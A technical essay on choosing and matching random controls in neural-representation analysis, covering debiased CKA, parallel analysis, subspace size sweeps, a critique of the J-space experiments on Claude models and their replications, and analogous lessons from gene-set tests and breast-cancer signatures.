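To compute CKA, researchers take the dot product of the activations for each pair of inputs in one representation, multiply it by the corresponding dot product in the other, and add up the results. Chance CKA rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs because the standard version includes each input paired with itself.

When the representations are unrelated, pairs of different inputs add nothing to the sum on average, but pairing an input with itself still raises it, because an input's dot product with itself is always positive. With n inputs and k independent dimensions of equal variance in each representation, chance similarity is about k/(k + n). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.01 at k = 10, 0.09 at k = 100 and 0.5 at k = 1,024.

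Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend a debiased version of centered kernel alignment, which leaves out each sample's similarity to itself and adjusts the centering to match. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with unrelated random matrices of 10 to 250,000 features. The standard score would be about 0.07 with 10 features and about 0.71 with 250,000, according to an approximation they cite. The debiased score stayed near zero across the whole range.

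They also compared image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at the same images. Shuffling which scan went with which image barely lowered the standard score, so most of that score didn't depend on the images. The same shuffling lowered the debiased score to zero. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), shuffling or adding noise even raised the standard score.

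*Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiased score is still wrong when researchers record only some of a population's neurons. Chance variation in which neurons they recorded averages out of the score's numerator but not its denominator, because the denominator compares each set of neurons with itself.

Gröger and colleagues use a correction that works for any similarity score. They shuffle the pairing of inputs many times and set τ to the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), where s is the observed score and s_max is its largest possible value. They set negative results to zero. Using the 95th percentile instead of the mean makes the correction stricter, because a score only slightly above the mean of the shuffled scores becomes zero. Corrected scores also depend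 on the percentile chosen.

### Using the data to choose k

Parallel analysis, which Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, introduced, estimates how many principal components stand out from noise. A common version works as follows:

1. Arrange the data with one row per sample and one column per coordinate, and shuffle each column separately. Each coordinate keeps its variance but loses its correlations with the others.
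2. Compute the variance along each principal component of the shuffled data, and repeat with new shuffles.
3. Keep the first real component if its variance exceeds the 95th percentile for first components in the shuffled data.
4. Compare the second component with shuffled second components, and continue until one fails.

Dobriban and Owen (2017) note in *Deterministic parallel analysis* that Horn simulated independent data instead of shuffling and used the mean instead of the 95th percentile.

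Each component needs its own threshold because PCA picks the directions in which the noise happens to vary most. In the earlier example of 100 noise vectors in 100 dimensions, the first component has a variance of nearly 4, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. An older rule, which keeps every component with a variance above 1, would keep about 39 of them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a real example from AI models' scores on six benchmarks. The second component had a variance of 1.49, which passes the older rule but is below the threshold of 1.92 from 10,000 shuffles.

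Parallel analysis detects correlations between coordinates, so its result depends on the choice of axes. It would find no components in the toy space, because the coordinates there are uncorrelated, even though ten of them account for 90% of the variance. If a random rotation mixed the coordinates, each would have a variance of about 1, and with enough samples the method would find all ten strong directions.

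A very strong component can also hide weaker ones, a problem that Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Suppose the rotated toy space gained a direction with variance 1,000. Shuffling would spread that variance over all the coordinates, giving each about 11 on average. The threshold would then be above 11, so the ten strong directions, with variance 9, would fail. This problem is likely to occur in language models with one dominant component. Dobriban and Owen subtract each component once it passes and then recompute the threshold, but *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) still describes existing versions of parallel analysis as sensitive to large signals.

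Chandak and Yun (2026), in *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, choose k by how well two halves of the data agree. Their method needs a distance between subspaces of unequal dimension. Overlap won't do, because a line inside a plane has an overlap of 1 with it, as if the two were the same. For subspaces of dimensions p and q with principal angles θᵢ, one of their two distances satisfies

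distance² = |p − q| + 2 Σ sin²θᵢ.

The first term is a penalty for unequal dimensions, and the second measures how far the smaller subspace tilts out of the larger. A line inside a plane is therefore at distance 1 from it. Yuan and Su's ten-dimensional concept subspace and five-dimensional control would have a squared distance of 5 even if the concept subspace contained the control. More data can reduce the tilt caused by noise but not the penalty.

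To choose k, they compare a reference subspace from one half of the data with subspaces of increasing size from the other half. Adding a direction to the growing subspace changes the squared distance by 1 − 2c, where c is the share of the new direction's squared length that lies in the reference subspace. The distance therefore falls while new directions lie within 45° of the reference and rises once they are mostly noise.

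In a simulation with 15 true signal directions, 1,000 features and only 100 samples, this distance selected 12 dimensions and Chandak and Yun's other distance selected 14. Splitting the data makes weak directions harder to detect, and they prove that equal halves are the best split. Their method and parallel analysis identify which components stand out from noise, but not which ones the network uses.

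### Does a sweep invite selective reporting?

Testing many values of k gives researchers more chances to find a favourable one. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%. Subspaces of neighbouring sizes usually share most of their directions, so the probability for a sweep is lower, though still above 5%.

Gröger and colleagues faced the same problem when they searched for the best match between the layers of two models. They shuffled the inputs, applied the same shuffle to every layer, recorded the highest score over all pairs of layers, and repeated this to build a null distribution for the maximum. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not work, because the result still rose with the number of layers. However, their upper bound on the inflation from searching grows slowly, in proportion to the square root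 of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from 10 comparisons to 100 raises the bound by about 41%.

The same approach works for the subspace size k. A researcher can draw an ordered set of perpendicular random directions and use the first k as the control at each size, so each draw gives one control curve. The researcher then converts the scores at each k to standard deviations above the control mean, so that sizes with a wide spread do not dominate, and compares the target's largest value over all k with the largest value on each control curve. If the target came from a fitting procedure, the control curves should come from the same procedure.

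The objection applies only to claims that the target subspace beats its control at some size k. If the claim is that it beats its control at every k in a range set in advance, adding sizes to the range makes a false positive less likely.

Reporting a single k is no safer if the researcher chose it after seeing the results. Yuan and Su picked k = 10 because their curve levelled off there, but they computed that curve on the same texts they then scored. The choice made little difference, since the concept score in GPT-2 XL was 0.310 at k = 8 and 0.323 at k = 17.

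## What to match when the object is not a linear subspace: the J-space experiments

The controls described so far, including the sweep over k, need a target that has a dimension. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a part of its Claude models' activations, the "J-space", that has no dimension. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-space carries only a small share of the variance but holds the concepts that a model can put into words and use in multi-step reasoning. Anthropic's researchers tested this with several kinds of control, each matched on a different property.

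### One direction for every token

The team builds the J-space for a given layer in three steps:

1. Compute how a small change to the residual stream at one token would change the final layer's state at that token and later ones. The matrix of these derivatives is a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over token positions and 1,000 prompts. This gives one d × d matrix, J.
3. For each token in the vocabulary, take the weights that the model uses to score that token from the final state, and multiply them by J. The result is the token's J-lens vector.

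Adding a little of the J-lens vector for "spider" to the residual stream makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to output "spider" then or later.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors typically span the whole stream. To define a smaller set, the team restricts the J-space to sums of at most k J-lens vectors with non-negative coefficients. They usually set k to 25 or less.

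Dimension cannot measure the size of such a set. For example, three vectors 120° apart in a plane span two dimensions, but the allowed points form only three rays from the origin if k = 1 and fill the plane if k = 2. When k = 1, the set is also not a subspace, because the sum of two allowed points can fall between the rays.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that the J-space is "not even a linear subspace". Each choice of 25 J-lens vectors gives a separate cone of allowed points, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁰⁰ such choices. No single matrix Q spans the J-space, so it has no principal angles and no projection QQᵀh. To find an activation's J-space component, the team runs a search that adds J-lens vectors until it has k of them.

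### Random sets of the same size

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, the team measured how much each additional vector improved the reconstruction of an activation. They compared this with the improvement from a random set of directions of the same size, and stopped counting when the J-lens vectors no longer did better. The median count was near zero in the first third of the layers and about 25 in a middle band, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the network. With k set to the median count, the J-lens vectors explained more variance than the random set, but the excess was never above 10%.

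This comparison is fair only if the random set has as many directions as the vocabulary has tokens and goes through the same search. Suppose an activation is pure noise in 5,120 dimensions. A random 25-dimensional subspace captures 25/5,120, or 0.5%, of its squared length on average. Searching 100,000 random directions for the best 25 raises this to about 6.5%. A researcher who drew only 25 directions for the control would wrongly attribute most of that difference to the J-space.

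Even a full random set differs from the J-lens vectors, because its vectors are nearly perpendicular, while J-lens vectors for related words may point in similar directions. Uniformly random vectors also don't favour the directions in which the activations vary most. A control drawn using the activations' covariance would explain more variance, so the J-lens vectors' excess over it would shrink. The claim that the J-space carries little variance is therefore safe. The count of 25 is less secure, because a stronger control would probably match the J-lens vectors at a smaller count.

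A count of 25 also does not mean 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them ranked highly in the J-lens at any point across all the middle layers, and only one or two in a single layer.

### Why J-lens vectors can carry any amount of variance

It may seem odd that directions with so much influence on the output carry so little of the activity. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that nothing in the method ties the two together. For a unit direction v, the strength of the averaged response is

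‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v).

The first factor, a(v), is the average length of the change that a small push along v causes in the final state. The second, ρ_τ, is between 0 and 1 and measures how consistently the change keeps the same direction from one later token to the next. The third, ρ_c, does the same across contexts. If a push along v changed the final state by a vector u in half of contexts and by −u in the other half, ρ_c would be 0 and the J-lens would miss v, even though the push changed the final state in every context.

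The formula does not include the variance along v. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the later layers multiply the first by 10 and the second by 1. The first coordinate then has the stronger response, regardless of how much each coordinate varies. It carries 1% of the total variance if the coordinates have variances of 1 and 99, and 99% if those variances are swapped.

This result concerns the directions to which J responds most strongly, not the J-space. The two are related because each token's J-lens vector is a mixture of those directions, weighted by the strength of the response and by how well the response matches the token's scoring weights. A small share of variance therefore doesn't rule out a large effect on the output, but it isn't evidence of one either.

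Ostrow and colleagues also measured the three factors in four open models. The directions that J favours were consistently more coherent than random ones, but principal components also had surprisingly large effects on the final state. In Qwen3-14B, they matched the J-lens directions on a(v) after the first five. High-variance directions are therefore a much stronger control for the J-space than uniformly random directions.

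### Swapping parts of equal length

The team's main evidence comes from swaps. For example, they ask the model to think of a sport and then name it. If it would normally answer "Soccer", they measure how strongly the activation at every token points along the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby". They then exchange the two amounts, and the model answers "Rugby" instead.

This does not show that the J-space has a special role, because a direction outside it might work equally well. To find out, the team computed a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They asked the model to talk about the concept, recorded the activation just before the response, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split this vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's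 variance.

Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders and 88% for swapping the J-lens vectors themselves.

The team rescaled all these changes to the same length. Otherwise the remainder would have been nearly four times as long as the J-space part, since √0.935/√0.065 is about 3.8. The comparison shows that the J-space part has more effect per unit of length, not that it has more effect at its original length.

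In a related experiment, the team varied the length of each part by adding it to the activations at a range of strengths, then asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. At its best strength, the J-space part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure J-lens vectors did. The remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength, so the choice of a particular length does not explain the gap.

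The way the team found the directions explains some of the result. J-lens vectors are constructed to be the directions that most increase the model's tendency to say particular words, and the experiment measures whether the model says a particular word. A closer control would use another set of directions with one labelled vector per token. The team ran such a control with the logit lens, which uses each token's scoring weights as its direction and leaves out J. In tests of multi-step reasoning, swaps along J-lens vectors changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along logit-lens vectors in all three Claude models tested.

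The split also depends on k. The remainder is only what the first 16 J-lens vectors the search picks leave unexplained. Since the J-lens vectors span the whole stream, a larger k would move more of the remainder into the J-space. Repeating the experiment over a range of k would show whether the gap depends on k.

### Reasoning through an unspoken step

The results on reasoning follow less directly from how the method is built. If a prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model must first work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

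The "spider" vector might contain some of the vector for "8", so the team compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer. The intermediate swap took effect earlier by about 17% of the network's depth, as expected if the model works out the animal first and then the number.

To compare the J-space with the rest of the activation, the team again built concept vectors without the J-lens, this time by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same unspoken concept. The J-space part, now made from 25 J-lens vectors, typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. On 90 prompts, swapping the J-space parts changed the answer to match the new concept 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the remainders.

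The description of this experiment does not mention rescaling to equal length. Without rescaling, the remainder would normally have made the larger change, because it holds most of each concept vector. Its lower success rate would then be stronger evidence for the J-space than the same rates at equal length.

Swapping the remainder still succeeded 28% of the time, and the team suspected that it worked indirectly, by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. When they repeated the swap while holding the relevant J-lens coordinates at their values from an unmodified run, the success rate fell to 6%. In the naming experiment, the same step reduced the rate from 5% to zero.

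Holding these coordinates fixed doesn't change the original swap, so a difference in the swap's length cannot explain the drop. But fixing them is also a second intervention, and it works against any change towards the new concept. Fixing an equal number of unrelated J-lens coordinates would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the network in general. Without that control, the result is good evidence that the effect passes through these particular coordinates, but it doesn't show that the J-space contains everything the network needs for the reasoning.

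### Comparing directions in the weights

The team also argues that the network's weights are organised to spread J-space content widely. They measured how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to a unit vector, relative to its typical response to random directions. In the middle layers, this gain rose to about 10 for J-lens vectors but stayed near 1 for the output directions of individual neurons in the previous block.

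Part of this difference is unsurprising, because J includes the effect of the next feed-forward block and J-lens vectors lean towards directions that the later layers amplify. High gain is close to what Ostrow and colleagues say the method selects.

Another comparison used directions from a sparse autoencoder, which learned them without the J-lens. The team sent each direction through J and the scoring weights and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. A sharp peak meant the direction lay close to the J-space. They sorted the directions by this measure and drew 2,000 from each of six bands, from the sharpest 1% to the bottom half. The sharpest band had the highest gain, and the bottom half stayed near the random level.

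Equal group sizes matter most in the next test, which matched each neuron's input weights to the closest autoencoder direction. A larger group would contain more of these matches by chance, whereas each of six equal groups would contain about 17%. The sharpest group contained up to 42%, and the bottom half contained 6%.

These groups have the same number of directions, vector length and origin, but they can still differ in how much activity they carry. The team found that autoencoder directions close to the J-space are active less often than average in later layers, but more strongly. The J-lens also still determines the sorting. The sharpness measure ignores the overall size of the response, which reduces this circularity but may not eliminate it.

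### Rotating the whole dictionary

Another control applies one random rotation R to all the J-lens vectors, so each vector v becomes Rv. The rotation preserves the vectors' lengths and the angles between them, so vectors for related words stay close together. It changes only how the set is oriented relative to the network's weights and activations.

Randomly rotating the whole dictionary is the closest equivalent of a dimension-matched control. Each rotated vector, taken alone, is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average it carries no more variance than a random direction, even if the original vectors all lay along high-variance directions. The control therefore matches the geometry within the dictionary but not the variance of the activations along its vectors.

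The team used it to study attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between tokens. They selected the 1% of heads in the middle layers that pass on J-lens vectors most strongly and with the least mixing. They then repeated the selection for the rotated vectors, for autoencoder directions and for the directions in which feed-forward neurons write.

Each set of directions had its own top 1% of heads, so the controls also match the search. Selecting heads this way would produce high scores for any set, but the heads chosen for the J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those chosen for any comparison set. The shared geometry of the dictionary cannot explain this difference.

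Researchers could separate two remaining explanations by rotating the tokens' scoring weights before multiplying them by J, instead of rotating the finished J-lens vectors. The new vectors would still favour directions with strong and consistent effects on the final state, but would no longer correspond to words. If they had equally good heads, the important property would be influence on later layers, not a link with vocabulary.

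### Matching attention heads

The team next removed the heads they had selected for the J-lens vectors. As controls, they removed five random sets, each with the same number of heads in the same layers. Matching the layers matters because removing an early head can have different effects from removing one near the output.

At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the J-lens readout stayed there after the team removed the selected heads, compared with 86% after the random removals. The model's most likely next token changed at 5% of positions with the selected heads removed and at 2% with random heads removed. The team concludes that the selected heads act on the J-space rather than directly on the output.

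These figures alone are weak support for that. Removing the selected heads caused a 33% loss from the readout, against 14% for the controls, a ratio of about 2.4. It also changed about 2.5 times as many predictions. The selected heads might simply be more active, since the controls do not match how much each head writes to the residual stream.

The implanted-thought experiment gives better evidence. Removing the selected heads cut the rate at which the model named the implanted concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing the random sets did not reduce it. Removing a control set that changes 5% of next-token predictions would show whether general disruption could also lower this rate.

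### Ablations of equal length

Ablating the J-space also differs from ablating a subspace because the directions removed, and the length of the resulting change, vary from token to token. At each token, the team finds the ten most active J-lens vectors and removes the activation's component along each. They leave out vectors for the ten most likely output tokens, so that the ablation does not simply prevent the model from saying its answer.

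Ablation over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to almost zero, but it had essentially no effect on several other tasks, including multiple-choice questions and judging the sentiment of a text. Since the ablation method was the same for every task, this contrast shows that the ablation does not impair all tasks equally. However, the unaffected tasks also tended to need shorter or simpler answers.

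The most detailed norm-matched controls come from an experiment that measured how often models' writing uses the language of thoughts and feelings. Ablating the J-space greatly reduced this rate in three Claude models, while control changes with the same norm at each token and layer left it near normal.

Additional controls used other dictionaries. One contained the model's own activations on unrelated text, and another contained the same activations with their main J-space components removed. Others contained autoencoder directions, including one limited to the directions least like the J-space. At each token, the team found the one or ten dictionary directions most aligned with the activation and weakened the activation along them.

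Like the J-space ablation, these controls can pick different directions for each token. Those made from real activations should also follow the directions of high variance. If they contain more activity than the J-space does, the researcher can remove only part of that activity, so that the removed component is as long as the one removed by the J-space ablation. Random subspaces often contain too little activity for this.

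Another experiment took its control from the J-space itself. The team gave the model sentences that implied a country or other concept without naming it, and asked the model to name a different one. Removing the implied concept's J-lens vector in the earlier middle layers made the model about five times as likely to name the forbidden concept. A change of the same length using another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect. This shows that the particular concept matters, but not that the J-space matters more than other parts of the activation, because both changes are inside the J-space.

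The same intervention can also change activations by different amounts. In one experiment, the team gave the model passages in one language and swapped that language's J-lens vector for another's. The model then named the wrong language but still continued the passage in the original language. The original language's name appeared about equally often in the J-lens readout in both tasks, so the swap had a similar amount to exchange in each.

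A similar experiment on line length swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties. The swap changed the model's answer when it had to state the length, but did not change where it broke the line. However, numbers were almost absent from the readout when the model was only continuing the text. Since a swap exchanges only what is present, it probably made a much smaller change in that task. The result agrees with the team's view that line breaks do not depend on the J-space, but the language experiment is a fairer comparison.

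| Control | What it equalises | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Random set of directions | Number of directions | Angles between them, share of activity |
| Swap of equal length | Length of the change | Variance, how the directions were found |
| Swap with J-lens coordinates held fixed | The original swap | Disturbance from holding them |
| Groups of autoencoder directions | Number, length and origin of directions | Strength and frequency of activity |
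| Rotated J-lens vectors | Number, lengths and mutual angles | Alignment with weights and activity |
| Random attention heads | Number and layers | Amount each head writes |
| Norm-matched ablation | Length of the change at each token and layer | Sensitivity of later layers to its direction |

None of these controls was designed to match both the J-space's variance and its influence on later layers. Matching the variance should be feasible, because at least 90% of the activation variance lies outside the J-space. The lack of a control matched on both matters least for the reasoning swaps. General damage could make a model answer a question about spiders wrongly, but it is unlikely to repeatedly produce the correct answer for ants. The lack matters more for the claim that the network treats J-lens vectors specially, since the method used to find them favours directions with large downstream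 effects.

### An independent replication

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote a commentary for the same collection as Dehaene and colleagues. His group reproduced several of the findings on the open model Qwen3.6-27B, using only 25 prompts to compute J. He found the swaps in multi-step reasoning especially convincing and saw them as strong evidence that models store intermediate results in a form that later computations can use.

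Nanda is more cautious about whether the J-space describes that store well. The J-space misses concepts with no single-token name, and averaging derivatives over prompts leaves noise in its directions. Other methods, such as probes or sparse autoencoders, might reach the same information. On some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer was about as effective as swapping the intermediate concept, so the clear order found in Claude may not always appear.

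The noise also affects what equal length means. If a J-lens vector only partly matches the model's real direction for a concept, removing it leaves some of the concept behind. A researcher can strengthen the intervention to compensate, but that also enlarges the error. In one of Anthropic's experiments, doubling the strength raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101 out of 192. The ordinary swap had therefore been too weak in some cases, so a failed swap is poor evidence that the J-space is not involved.

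### Who did what to whom

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the J-space records relationships between concepts. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts in different roles. The team trained linear probes to tell whether a person in a sentence was acting or being acted on. The table gives the probes' accuracy at the end of the sentence. Chance accuracy is 0.50.

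| Model | J-space component | Random subspace | Remainder outside the J-space | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.587 | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.573 | 0.589 | 0.949 | 0.975 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.574 | 0.590 | 0.974 | 0.978 |

The J-space component came from the 16 J-lens vectors that best fitted each activation, and the random subspace had 16 dimensions. In Qwen, whose residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, a random subspace of that size carries about 0.3% of an activation's squared length on average. The random subspace still gave the probe more information about roles than the J-space component did. In the two Gemma models the difference was only 0.016, so the safer conclusion there is that the J-space component did no better. Using more flexible probes or different penalties on large weights did not make the J-space component outperform the random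 subspace.

However, the number 16 means different things for the two. The random subspace was the same for every sentence in a run, so the probe always saw the same 16 coordinates. The J-space component used a new choice of 16 vectors each time, and over many sentences those choices can cover far more than 16 dimensions. That gives the probe more dimensions in which to find roles, which makes its low accuracy on the J-space component more striking. But small differences between sentences can change which vectors the search selects, and this might hide a signal that a fixed projection keeps.

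A rotated set of J-lens vectors would help distinguish these explanations. If the same search through the rotated set gave equally low accuracy, the search would be losing the information. If the rotated set gave higher accuracy, the original J-lens vectors would be unusually poor at representing roles.

Dawlah and colleagues also ablated the ten most active J-lens directions at a single layer. They measured what fraction of the model's preference for the correct role disappeared, then subtracted the corresponding fraction for a question about which person matched a description. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, ablation at the person's name gave a difference of 0.275, compared with 0.006 for a random subspace of the same rank. The two ablations also removed vectors of nearly the same length, so neither the number of dimensions nor the amount removed explains the gap.

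The other two models showed no clear damage specific to roles. In Qwen, the J-space ablation had almost no effect on roles, even though the change it made was about five times as long as the random one. The larger change strengthens the negative result. In Gemma-3-12B, ablation at the name gave 0.273, compared with 0.101 for the random subspace, but it also damaged the comparison question, and the team does not count it as evidence about roles.

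The positive result in Gemma-3-27B-IT is consistent with its poor probe accuracy in the table. That accuracy was measured at the end of the sentence, where ablation had no effect, and the damage came from ablation at the name. Gemma-3-27B-IT is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is also the only one of the three models trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear why the models differ.

A third experiment pushed activations along a direction fitted to a person's role. On Gemma-3-12B this changed the model's answers about roles, while a random push of the same length did almost nothing. A harder control, a push fitted to someone who wasn't in the sentence, had about as much effect as the real push on a measure of whether the assignment of roles changed. The random control alone would have made the role direction look more specific than it was. However, a separate check on the strength of the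 team's edits failed in all three models, so the edits may have been too weak to change the assignment.

### Comparing language and vision models

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether different models arrange their J-lens vectors in similar ways. They use "J-space" for the whole arrangement of vectors, not for sparse combinations of them. In each of 23 language models, they computed the cosine between every pair of J-lens vectors for 1,456 words. They then used debiased CKA to compare models from different families.

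The average similarity was 0.78 in late layers, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. But shuffling removes every relationship between words, including those in the weights that score tokens. Using those weights without J gave a similarity of 0.64, and keeping them but replacing the trained layers with newly initialised ones gave 0.57. These baselines have the same words, number of vectors and width as the J-lens vectors, and differ only in how the vectors are computed.

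Most of the 0.78 was therefore available without the trained layers. The trained layers still add something, since J-lens vectors close 39% of the gap between 0.64 and perfect similarity. Murphy and Brostow also removed the part of the similarity that word co-occurrence statistics could predict, and 0.72 remained.

They next tested whether a vector from one model could steer another. They fitted a rotation on 1,446 words, none of which named a test object. They then took the difference between a language model's vectors for two objects, such as "elephant" and "dog", and added it to the image patches inside Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Across four language models, the vision model named the new object in 87% of tests.

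Rotations fitted to GloVe, a set of word vectors computed from text statistics, succeeded 51% of the time. GloVe vectors have only 300 dimensions, so Murphy and Brostow also limited the J-lens rotation to rank 300, which lowered its success rate to 74%. More than a third of the original advantage over GloVe therefore came from using more dimensions, but a 23-point gap remained at equal rank. The scoring weights without J trailed the J-lens vectors by only about six points in each of three sizes of the vision model.

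The method also worked, more weakly, on image classifiers that had never seen text. A language model's rotated vector raised the matching class's score by 3.10 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.06 for a rotation fitted to shuffled names and 13.5 for the classifier's own vector. About two-thirds of the transferred effect also went to closely related classes, so much of the transferred information was about the general kind of object.

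The choice of length could even reverse a comparison. Murphy and Brostow compared the rotation into Qwen3-VL-2B with the best linear map, which can also stretch the vectors. At a strength of 0.05, the linear map succeeded in 85% of tests and the rotation in 72%. At 0.08, the strength that separate tests had picked for the rotation, the rotation succeeded in 87% and the linear map did worse than it had at 0.05. The rotation was therefore slightly better when each method used its own calibrated strength.

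## How closely a control should resemble its target: evidence from genetics, ecology and neuroscience

If a control resembles its target too little, researchers may mistake ordinary differences between them, such as in the variance they carry, for the structure they are looking for. A control that resembles its target too closely shares that structure, so the comparison hides a real effect. Geneticists and ecologists argued about this trade-off long before researchers began ablating language models, and a team of neuroscientists recently compared four controls on the same recordings.

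### Two ways to test a set of genes

A gene's expression is the amount of RNA that cells make from it. Researchers often measure the expression of thousands of genes in two groups of people, such as patients and healthy volunteers, and then test sets of genes that share a function. Goeman and Bühlmann divided these tests into two kinds in 2007, and *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* describes each kind by its null hypothesis. The null hypothesis of a self-contained test is that the genes in the set do not differ in expression between the groups. The null hypothesis of a competitive test is that the genes in the set differ no more than the other genes in the experiment.

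Suppose a disease changes the expression of 30% of all genes, including 30% of the genes in a set of 50. With enough patients, a self-contained test will detect the change, while a competitive test should find nothing unusual about the set. Fridley, Jenkins and Biernacka (2010), in *Self-Contained Gene-Set Analysis of Expression Data*, mention reports that self-contained tests are more powerful, but that is partly because any effect in the set is enough for a positive result. *Self-Contained Statistical Analysis of Gene Sets* points out that the result of a competitive test depends on the number and nature of the other genes measured. A set that stands out among all human genes might not stand out in an experiment that measured only genes already linked to the disease.

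Self-contained tests usually shuffle people's group labels, while many competitive tests draw random sets of genes. Goeman and Bühlmann objected to drawing genes because it treats them as statistically independent, an assumption that *A Biological Evaluation of Six Gene Set Analysis Methods* calls untenable. When each gene is scored by how much it differs between the groups, the scores of related genes rise and fall together from one sample of people to the next. For 50 genes with an average correlation of 0.1, the variance of the mean score is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be for independent genes. A threshold meant to give 5% false positives would then give about 25%.

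Comparing a subspace with random subspaces is a competitive test, while a self-contained test checks whether a probe in that subspace does better than it would with shuffled labels. A subspace can easily pass the self-contained test and fail the competitive one, because probes can read many properties of the input from almost anywhere in the activation space. Goeman and Bühlmann's objection also applies here. The spread of scores across random subspaces, all tested on the same prompts, does not measure how much the target's own score would change with new prompts. Researchers have to resample the prompts to estimate that.

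Random gene sets and random subspaces are not analogous in what they contain. Each gene in a random set is a discrete, working part of the cell, but a random direction in activation space is usually a mixture of many features, and the network may never use that mixture. A random selection of neurons or dictionary features is closer to a random gene set, which is one reason to compare self-correction features with other features, as *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* does. However, biologists broadly agree on what the genes are, whereas two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can produce different features.

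### Random genes that predict survival

Cancer researchers often look for a signature, a set of genes whose combined expression marks a biological process. If the signature also predicts how long patients survive, they may conclude that the process helps drive the disease. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning on data from 295 breast-cancer patients. For each signature, they computed the first principal component of its genes, split the patients at the median of that component and compared the survival of the two halves.

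Three gene signatures with no apparent connection to cancer all predicted survival. One was for the effect of laughter after a meal, one for the location of skin cells on the body, and one for social defeat in mice. At the usual 5% threshold, 67% of 1,890 gene sets from a general database also predicted survival, as did 77% of random sets of the same sizes.

Venet and colleagues then compared each of 47 published breast-cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Forty-two of the signatures predicted survival by the ordinary test. Only 18 did better than 95% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Larger random sets predicted survival more often. About 26% of single genes did so, compared with more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes. Every random set matched to the two largest signatures, of 714 and 1,345 genes, predicted survival.

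The random sets worked because a single factor, how fast cells are dividing, affects much of the genome in these tumours. To measure it, Venet and colleagues took the 131 genes whose expression in healthy tissue most closely followed that of PCNA, a gene involved in copying DNA. The median expression of these genes correlated with the expression of 58% of the genes measured in the tumours. The more closely a published signature followed this median, the better it predicted survival (R² = 0.9).

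A simple model shows why larger sets do better. Suppose each gene has a correlation of 0.3 with the common factor and the rest of its variation is independent noise. The correlation with the factor is then 0.70 for the average of ten genes and 0.95 for the average of 100. A large enough set recovers the factor almost perfectly, whichever genes it contains.

Other researchers had tried to rule out cell division by deleting the genes known to be involved in it. This did not work for the stem-cell signature that Venet and colleagues examined, because its remaining genes were still far more correlated with the index of cell division than genes in general. Venet and colleagues instead subtracted from each gene's expression the part that the index predicted. This was much more effective, and most published signatures lost nearly all their power to predict survival. To check the subtraction, the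 team repeated it with the index shuffled among the patients, and the signatures predicted survival as well as they had before any subtraction.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* raises two objections. First, the random sets could predict survival in either direction, whereas a biological signature should predict it in a particular direction. The article estimates that requiring the right direction would halve the number of random successes, and halve it again for signatures that combine genes with increased and decreased expression. But a quarter of 77% is still 19%, well above the 5% expected by chance. Second, Venet and colleagues tested the three unrelated signatures on only one group of patients, and a random signature should fail on others. But their size-matched comparison also covered a second group, in which only about 30% of the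 published signatures beat the best 5% of random sets.

Random gene sets predict outcome less well in some diseases. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a procedure-matched control of more than five million signatures, built by the same method as the real one but from randomly chosen genes. Only 1,138 predicted outcome in all three validation groups of patients, and none of those did so in a fourth group. How hard a random control is to beat therefore depends on whether a process like cell division affects the whole dataset.

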